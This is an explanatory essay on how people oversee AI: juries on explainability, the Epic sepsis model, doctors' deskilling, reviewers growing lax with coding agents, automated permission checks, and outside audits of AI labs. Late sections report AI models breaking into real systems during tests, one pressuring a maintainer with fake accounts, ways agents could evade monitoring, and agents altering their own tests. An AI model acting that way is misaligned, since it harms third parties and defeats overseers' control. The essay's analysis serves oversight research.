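Two citizens' juries in England gave people longer to think and more realistic options. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe how 36 people in Manchester and Coventry spent five days hearing from experts and debating four uses of AI. In each case they could choose one of three systems:

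| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below a human expert | Full | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B | Equal to a human expert | Partial | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C | Above a human expert | None | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The last four columns give the number of votes. In both medical cases, a large majority chose the most accurate system. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In the other two cases, jurors wanted people to learn from the decision so that, for example, a rejected applicant could improve. They also worried more about bias in the data.

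The jury results may exaggerate the difference. In the medical cases, jurors heard from people close to the patients' experience, including someone waiting for a kidney. In the other cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from rejected applicants or offenders. Doctors may also see the matter differently from patients. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, though the physicians were not asked to give up any accuracy for it.

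Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, tested the problem of wording. They asked 468 people to choose a system for an organisation. The options were 75% accurate with full transparency, 85% accurate with partial transparency, or 95% accurate with none. Some people read about accuracy rates and others about error rates. This made no significant difference to what they chose, which makes it less likely that the word "mistakes" produced the earlier result. (It did affect trust, which was higher when people read about accuracy.)

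Participants again favoured accuracy more in medicine. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.7 times as high there as in criminal justice, and 1.9 times as high as in hiring or credit scoring. But the average choice across all four settings was almost exactly the middle option. The setting, the wording and whether people had to justify their choice together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices.

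People therefore don't seem to lose interest in explanations just because a system performs well, but many will give them up for better performance, especially in medicine. However, participants were answering questions about imaginary systems, and in the trade-off studies the researchers told them how accurate each option was. Hospitals often have to find that out for themselves.

### The Epic sepsis model

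Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients usually do better if they get antibiotics quickly. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, built a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from those records and could alert staff. Epic developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals were using it, although independent researchers had published little about how well it worked.

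Epic reported a score between 0.76 and 0.83 on a common measure called the area under the curve. It measures the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model scored 0.63. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, it raised an alert during 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 843 of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so for each of them staff would also have had to examine about seven patients without it.

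Epic replied that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it. A hospital can change the threshold to reduce either missed cases or false alarms, but reducing one increases the other. The score of 0.63 does not depend on any threshold, so this kind of tuning would not have improved it.

The model used logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors, rather than a neural network. Most statisticians could have followed it, but outsiders found it hard to examine because it was proprietary. Nussberger and colleagues mention a similar case, in which officials blamed a "very complex algorithm" for offering Covid-19 vaccines to administrators before frontline staff. The algorithm was actually a fairly simple set of rules that people had written by hand. Using simple models, as Rudin prefers, would not have solved either problem unless someone had also looked at the formula.

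One of the factors in Epic's model was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. This could improve its score on old records without helping anybody, since a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. In 2024 another Michigan team tested the model on about 77,000 hospital stays. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, but 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before doctors had ordered a blood culture, it did about as well as a coin toss. Someone could have suspected this problem from reading the formula and measured it with a test that accounted for timing.

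By then Epic had revised the model. The medical news site STAT reported in October 2022 that the new version no longer relied on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan results apply to the original version and provide little evidence of how well the new one works.

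Even the original model may have helped some patients. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients and sent the model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists for about half of them. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3 hours for the others. This supports Hatherley and colleagues' point about the gap between accuracy and outcomes. Here, though, the model was more useful than its accuracy would suggest, because even a mediocre alert can help if it reaches people who respond quickly.

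The story fits both rival predictions. Hospitals trusted a familiar supplier, and each could assume that the others had checked the model, as website operators did with OpenSSL. Researchers tested the model only after it had spread, when its wide use gave them a reason to. A revision followed their results. Checking is still uneven. Paige Nong and colleagues found that about 65% of the American hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models, and that 61% of those had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data.

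### When doctors work without the AI

Hospitals often rely on doctors to catch an AI system's mistakes, which works only if the doctors can still do the task themselves. Some of the English jurors worried that doctors would depend too heavily on AI and lose skills. A Polish study, published in August 2025 in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, offers some of the first evidence on this from ordinary practice.

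During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marked suspicious growths on the screen. Doctors then used it for only some patients. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared the colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three months after.

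Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

In an earlier American study of more than 300,000 colonoscopies, each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk that the patient would later develop bowel cancer. If that relationship is causal and applies in Poland, the six-point fall would raise the risk by about a fifth.

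The study doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. It didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, and doctors may have used AI for different kinds of patients. The centres also became much busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas whatever equipment they use. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. That would be odd if lost skill were the whole explanation, because the AI was there to make up for it. A change in the patients or the workload could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

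If the effect is real, it could be a loss of attention rather than knowledge. Doctors who expect a box to appear around anything suspicious may search the rest of the screen less carefully, and might recover the habit after a few weeks without AI. Véliz and colleagues warn of this kind of complacency and wonder whether transparency would reduce it. The Polish study can't show whether it would, because it did not compare AI systems that gave explanations with ones that didn't. A better test of the effect would be to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then measure how well they all perform without it.

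Trainees may face a larger problem than the experienced doctors in this study. Someone who learns colonoscopy with AI from the first day may never develop the skill, like the junior bankers Anthony observed who ran tools they did not understand. Whether this matters depends on the doctor's role. If the AI is always available and better than any doctor, patients may lose little, just as few people suffer because accountants no longer do long division by hand. But if a hospital counts on doctors to notice when the AI fails, they still need the skill.

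Doctors could preserve and measure the skill by performing some colonoscopies without AI and tracking what they find, but those patients would lose whatever help the AI provides. If AI raised the detection rate by five percentage points, doing one colonoscopy in ten without it would lower the overall rate by half a point. A hospital could avoid much of that loss by having doctors practise on recorded colonoscopies in which experts have already identified the adenomas. This would test whether a doctor would still notice a growth that the AI missed, though not how well the doctor moves the camera.

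## Coding agents and the people who review them

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by reading and editing files, running commands, and trying again when something fails. The programmers who supervise it have to catch its mistakes, much as doctors do with a diagnostic AI, but the programmers' decisions leave a far more detailed record.

People can check a coding agent's work at two points. While it works, the agent may ask permission before each step, unless the user has turned on automatic approval. When it finishes, it can submit its code as a pull request, a proposed change that a reviewer reads before anyone adds it to the project. Both checks come up often. In 2026 Anthropic reported that people who use its agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

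### Seven months of reviews

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that scrutiny changes with experience. It uses public records of pull requests that five coding agents submitted between January and July 2025 to projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It follows the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, across a total of 11,429 reviews.

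Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved the code in 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. The share in which they asked for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. (The remaining reviews were comments without a verdict, so the low approval rate does not mean that reviewers rejected most of the code.)

Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up on the same data, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) report almost identical figures for the tenths, but only for the 173 people with 20 or more reviews. The larger rise may therefore describe heavy reviewers rather than all 400.

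Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Those whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate stayed steady wrote about as many as before. But the typical wait from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think pull requests spent longer in a queue and reviewers then spent less time reading them. The records show only the total wait, so the claim about reading time is a guess.

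Reviewers becoming more lenient towards everyone does not explain the rise in approval of agent-written code. To check for this, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of 6,618 pull requests by human programmers in the same projects. In January 2025 reviewers approved human-written code in 37.8% of reviews and agent-written code in 30.7%. By June the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, and by July the rate for agent-written code had reached 41.7%. The follow-up paper describes the rate for human-written code as having no clear direction, which also does not fit a general rise in leniency.

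The other controls are weaker. Later pull requests were no smaller than earlier ones, but a small change can be hard to get right. A reviewer's experience predicted approval while the calendar date hardly did, but the two are hard to separate because they rise together for each person and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer. Among people who had reviewed several agents, approval rose by about nine or ten points for each of the three most common agents. Improvement in a single agent could not explain this, but improvement across agents might, since the makers of all the main agents updated them during 2025.

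### Habituation or trust calibration?

Habituation is a decline in attention after repeated exposure to something that has caused no trouble. Trust calibration means adjusting one's reliance on a system to match its reliability. Either could raise approval rates, but how much bad code gets through depends heavily on which one is responsible.

Suppose 1,000 early pull requests include 200 good ones and 800 with a serious flaw. Reviewers approve 180 of the good ones and 100 of the flawed ones, an approval rate of 28%. If the agents improve until 380 are good, equally careful reviewers will approve about 342 good ones and 78 flawed ones, raising the rate to 42%. If the agents do not improve but reviewers grow careless and approve 240 of the flawed ones, the rate also rises to 42%, but about three times as many flawed pull requests get through.

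Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the code improved. They lean towards habituation because of the comments, arguing that people who were merely adjusting their trust would have approved more but inspected just as deeply. This argument is not very strong, because reviewers mostly comment when they object to something, so better code would get fewer comments from an equally careful reader. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might also sensibly inspect its code less.

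The follow-up gives less support for habituation. Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, but Yu and colleagues found no steady decline in how varied, technical or constructive the comments were. The average comment was about 17.5 words long in both the first tenth and the last.

A third possibility is that people learned what to ask for. A programmer who discovers that an agent handles tests well and database changes badly can give it more tests. Approval would then rise even if neither the agent nor the reviewer had changed.

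### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic studied the other check, permission for each step, using records from Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

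Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A driving instructor can make a similar change as a pupil improves without being neglectful.

The reasons for interrupting support this only in part. The most common, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. A rise in interruptions therefore doesn't show that people catch a larger share of dangerous actions.

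The experienced users were also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number, so the comparison may partly reflect who kept using the agent rather than changes in individual users' behavior.

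Anthropic's best evidence for trust calibration came from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures pair a change in supervision with a measure of quality, which the GitHub study could not do. However, Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to judge whether each task succeeded.

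Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it work for longer. The company also used the study to advise against rules requiring people to approve every action, saying they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The advice may be right, but the interruption figures alone are weak evidence for it.

### What developers fear and what they check

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they reviewed their coding agents' code and approved the agents' actions. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The actions included running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords.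 Such actions can do damage that never appears in the finished code, so a careful code review would miss it.

Most respondents were very concerned about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, but this did not make them more careful. Of those who knew of a security incident or bad practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. For most kinds of action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported giving approval without close review more often than other developers did.

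At least for actions, these answers count against the rival prediction that higher stakes bring more scrutiny. The answers about code were more encouraging. When a pull request contained a lot of AI-written code, 57% paid more attention to whether it was needlessly large or complex, and only 7% reviewed it in roughly the usual way. But half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

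Respondents were describing their own habits. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be reasonable, and some respondents may have been watching the agent work instead, as Anthropic's account suggests. Wu and colleagues had to discard nearly two-thirds of their 583 submissions, many because people answered suspiciously fast.

Companies that sell code-checking tools publish similar surveys. In one that Sonar released in January 2026, 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before saving it to a project. Sonar gains from alarm about this gap, and many of the other 52% may check most of the time.

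### Software its operator could not read

In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) describe someone who had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't carefully review code herself. She used coding agents to build and run a platform that handled scheduling, payroll and notes for a healthcare practice, and other agents reviewed the code. She kept patients' data out of the agents' reach, tried each change on a private copy of the system, and approved every release herself.

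This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. The checks on everything else sometimes failed without anyone noticing. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so if 80 of 100 checks had passed and the other 20 had returned nothing, it would have shown 100%. In the worst incident, a monitor wrongly classified a long job as a failure and repeatedly triggered an automatic repair, which disrupted the platform.

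The operator became less trusting as she gained experience. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. She had her tests checked by recreating the failures they were supposed to catch and seeing whether the tests raised an alarm. This fits Latour's reversible blackboxing, because failures had reopened the box, though here the checks had failed. The reviewing agents used the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared blind spots that she had no way to discover.

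A single case cannot show how common such problems are, or that she should have read the code. Ferris and Bonilla point out that programmers once wrote machine code by hand, and that reading all of it became less practical when compilers began to produce it in the 1950s. The profession gradually developed standard tests and mathematical proofs for compilers instead. But a compiler translates exact instructions, while a coding agent has to guess what a vague request means and may change the tests meant to check its work.

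### Letting software approve

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code, in which a second AI model, instead of the user, decides whether each risky action may go ahead. In August it began to make this the default, and by 12 November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). New users no longer begin by approving each step, so they largely skip the gradual change that Anthropic measured in February.

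The second model reads the user's requests and the proposed action. It does not see the agent's own explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage reconsiders those flags. Reading files and editing them within the project skip this check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

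In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy a pull request does not give permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of critical systems.

An outside test in April found a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that were deliberately vague about how far the agent should go. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. It did not check file edits, which made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something, but it also missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did check. Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks were much harder than ordinary use, so their figure does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, but it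 does show that the miss rate depends heavily on what people ask for. Anthropic has since changed the system.

The human approvers that Claude Code's auto mode replaced were also doing badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate is not alarming in itself. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each person's session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

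The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks more like habituation than trust calibration. By the 3/n rule, 50 harmless requests rule out only danger rates above about 6%, and a 6% risk is far too high for commands that can destroy data. The participants in Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments likewise took more risks without good evidence that they were safer. However, tiredness could explain some of the drop, and people who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

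Human reviewers would have added very little to the automated check. They refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. Some of the same commands were apparently hard for both to recognise.

This was the vendor's own study, and the testers worked in a test environment. Someone whose company's database is at stake might read more carefully. Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, but users choose their mode, and some may choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Simon Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted that constant approval requests wear people down, but he wanted more independent confirmation and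 pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would have gone through.

Automatic approval seems justified when the alternative is a person who clicks "yes" without reading, but much less clearly so when it is an expert who checks a handful of important actions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans an agent presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Asking people less often, about more important things, might keep their attention. Users who stop seeing commands may also lose the ability to judge them, as the Polish doctors may have lost some of their skill at spotting growths.

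AI is taking over code review as well. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs that people had found in open-source projects and gave AI reviewers the pull requests that had introduced them. The best reviewer identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. The best score was 64.2% on bugs that the original reviewers had missed and people discovered only after the code was merged.

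The AI reviewers did much worse on private code from a large company, where reviews more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. The scores also leave out any bug that nobody has found yet. Adding an AI reviewer to a human one may help less than these results suggest. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time.

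### Planting known defects

Researchers could separate habituation from trust calibration by planting known defects in pull requests at a fixed rate and tracking, over several months, how many of them reviewers catch. Anthropic's August test came close, but it planted one command per person in a single session and tested commands rather than code.

A fall in detection would not by itself prove habituation, because a reviewer who correctly concludes that an agent has improved may reasonably read its code less closely. The researchers would need two groups of reviewers. The first would review pull requests drawn in random order from a fixed pool, so the code would not improve and reviewers would have no good reason to relax. The second would review pull requests in which the agents' own defects gradually became rarer while planted defects stayed at the same rate. An equal fall in detection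 in both groups would show that reviewers were habituating, while a fall only in the second would show that they were responding to better code.

Such a study would be large but feasible, since the GitHub data already contained 11,429 reviews. Each group would need about 170 planted defects at the start and 170 at the end to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 45%. If one pull request in 20 contained a planted defect, that would take about 6,800 reviews per group, and somewhat more because one person's reviews tend to be alike.

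Planting defects could also make reviewers more alert, so a study that planted too many might prevent the habituation it was meant to detect. Airport security inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. Projects would have to agree in advance, and someone would have to remove every defect before release. In 2021 the maintainers of Linux banned the University of Minnesota from contributing after its researchers submitted deliberately flawed code without permission.

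A cheaper study could use existing records. Yang and colleagues traced bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them, and the same method would work on the code that Yu's 400 reviewers approved. Counting only the bugs that each reviewer missed would be misleading, because better agents leave fewer bugs to miss. If reviewers first caught 50 of 100 bugs and later caught 20 of 60, the number they missed would fall from 50 to 40 even though their detection rate had dropped from 50% to 33%. Researchers would have to compare the bugs each reviewer caught with those found after approval, and allow the same amount of time for bugs to surface in early and late code.

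## Leading AI developers: disclosure and outside audits

Reviewers can read the code that an agent submits, but outsiders who want to know how a company trained or tested the model behind it depend largely on what the company publishes. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much AI companies disclose. (Foundation models are large AI models that people adapt to many uses.) The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, while AI companies were becoming some of the most valuable in the world. Much of the fall has causes other than success making the companies more secretive.

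### How the index is scored

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 questions about each company and its flagship model. Of the 100 questions, 34 cover what went into the model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles problems. A company gets a point for each question it answers publicly in enough detail. The index measures openness rather than good conduct, so a company that publishes its carbon emissions gets the point however high they are.

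Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then dispute its scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points. Nine companies appeared in both 2024 and 2025:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
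| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Companies new to the index account for about half of the 17-point fall in the average. The nine returning companies averaged 49 in 2025, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The returning companies' own scores fell by about six points on average, which accounts for roughly another third. The rest comes from companies that scored well in 2024 and then dropped out.

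Even the six points are hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and altered the other 36. Some became stricter. In 2024 a company could get a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Others became easier, such as those that asked for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. IBM and Writer improved a lot on the new questions, so the changes did not make a lower score inevitable.

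The researchers also collected information differently. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, so the researchers had to prepare theirs from public information. Companies whose reports the researchers prepared scored about half as high as those that wrote their own. This probably explains part of Mistral's fall, although a company that stops answering questions has also become less open. Across the industry, 14 companies submitted reports in 2024 and only seven did in 2025. One that declined said its team was too busy.

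The best evidence of a real decline in disclosure is information that companies have stopped publishing. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, but neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 was so late that British lawmakers questioned the delay, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

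### Success and secrecy

Wan and colleagues connect these losses to AI's change from a research discipline into a commercial market. *Audit Cards* (2025) also notes that transparency declined as the most advanced work moved from universities to companies. The companies' explanations support this. Google said that figures on its computing power could help competitors work out its methods, and Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property in its answers to 27 of the 100 questions. Copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, give companies another reason not to describe their training data.

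This is not quite blackboxing, because outsiders still wanted to look. The companies now had more to lose by letting them.

Commercial success does not always make companies more secretive. The average score rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, when the industry was also booming, though much of that rise came from a new requirement that companies submit reports. The three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to other businesses. These customers take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, so they have reason to ask what went into it. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon's score rose by 27 points and Anthropic's by ten, while OpenAI's fell by 13. Three editions covering so few companies are not enough to separate the effect of success from those of customers, lawsuits and managers' preferences.

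However, companies are much more open about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 published test results on their model's abilities, but only four tested its risks before release and published the results when they released it. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so outsiders could not tell how much this had raised the scores.

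### The incidents of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned, meaning roughly that the models had not acted as a developer would want, but found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

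Other companies had similar incidents. One of OpenAI's agents got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. In September OpenAI said its models might also have targeted US government websites.

In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against cyberattacks, so the test did not resemble ordinary use. The institute said no harm resulted.

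The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why this had happened, and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). It tested whether the model had failed to realise that a real person was involved, but telling it that the target was real and had nothing to do with the test did not make it attack less often. When the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said it would be harmful, so a test that only asked questions would have missed the problem. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

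The public learned about the companies' incidents mainly because the companies reported them. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits them for this but points out that nobody outside the labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. An investigator of an AI incident usually needs the developer's records, model and permission, whereas a crash investigator can examine the wreckage even if the manufacturer doesn't cooperate.

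### Slowing down and watching more closely

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. Several other researchers and industry leaders made similar calls. According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), they had come to believe that people might soon lose control of AI, partly because of the incidents and partly because progress seemed to be speeding up. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that, to improve safety, they had slowed some of their reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

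A slower pace would give each model a longer track record before it was replaced, and give evaluators more time to study it. But a company that slowed down alone would lose some of its lead over its rivals. Cotra supports further slowing by individual companies but thinks a lasting reduction in the risk will probably require common technical standards, enforced across the industry and between countries.

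OpenAI also began to monitor its own agents more widely. Two outside researchers, from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring with deep access to its systems. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all. It now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra, as it explained in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

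This scrutiny was more thorough than a benchmark. The researchers examined the company's safeguards as well as its model, and they found a gap that would not have appeared in any test score.

### Laws that ask for disclosure

State legislators had considered mandatory audits before any of these incidents. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A law he signed in 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model's most serious risks, but the law as passed does not require them to use outside evaluators. New York's governor signed a similar disclosure law in December 2025.

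The European Union went somewhat further. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and they can face penalties from 2 August 2026. Companies can comply by following a code of practice that includes outside evaluation of the most advanced models. Seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the whole code, but Meta did not sign.

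In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order creating a federal process to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models. The government can spend up to a month examining a model before its release, but developers choose whether to take part (Newsday, 2026). In September a group of organisations asked the White House to publish the framework it uses for these reviews. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews too, and that Congress needs to read the framework before it writes its own rules.

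### What the developers agreed to

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord on 29 September. The companies promised to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of each company's board review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It is voluntary, although its text allows that governments might later turn the steps into law.

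The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give these terms from the White House's statement:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
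| Engage an outside auditor for the same purpose | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for a first compliance review by independent board members | 31 January 2027 |

The controls are supposed to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such access is close to what had gone wrong over the summer.

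The terms are much weaker than "six companies will submit to audits" might suggest. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the reported terms do not require the company to publish the results or give the auditor any particular access. The board committee could meet in January before the auditor has found anything. The last commitment is also only an aim.

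An auditor needs criteria to audit against, and here the companies will write them. Their minimum standards are due a month after they hire their auditors. If a company promises only to log what its agents do, an auditor might truthfully report that it keeps its promise even if nobody reads the logs. Shared minimum standards would make it harder to pass an audit with such a weak promise, and the September accord could still lead to them.

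Starting this way has some merit. The six companies include most of the leading American developers, and a company that has hired an auditor and set up a board committee will find it harder to argue later that audits are impractical. Starting with vague terms may also be better than spending years working out precise ones while the models change.

### Who pays, and who can publish

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law regulates those auditors, and they follow accounting standards that their clients did not write. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

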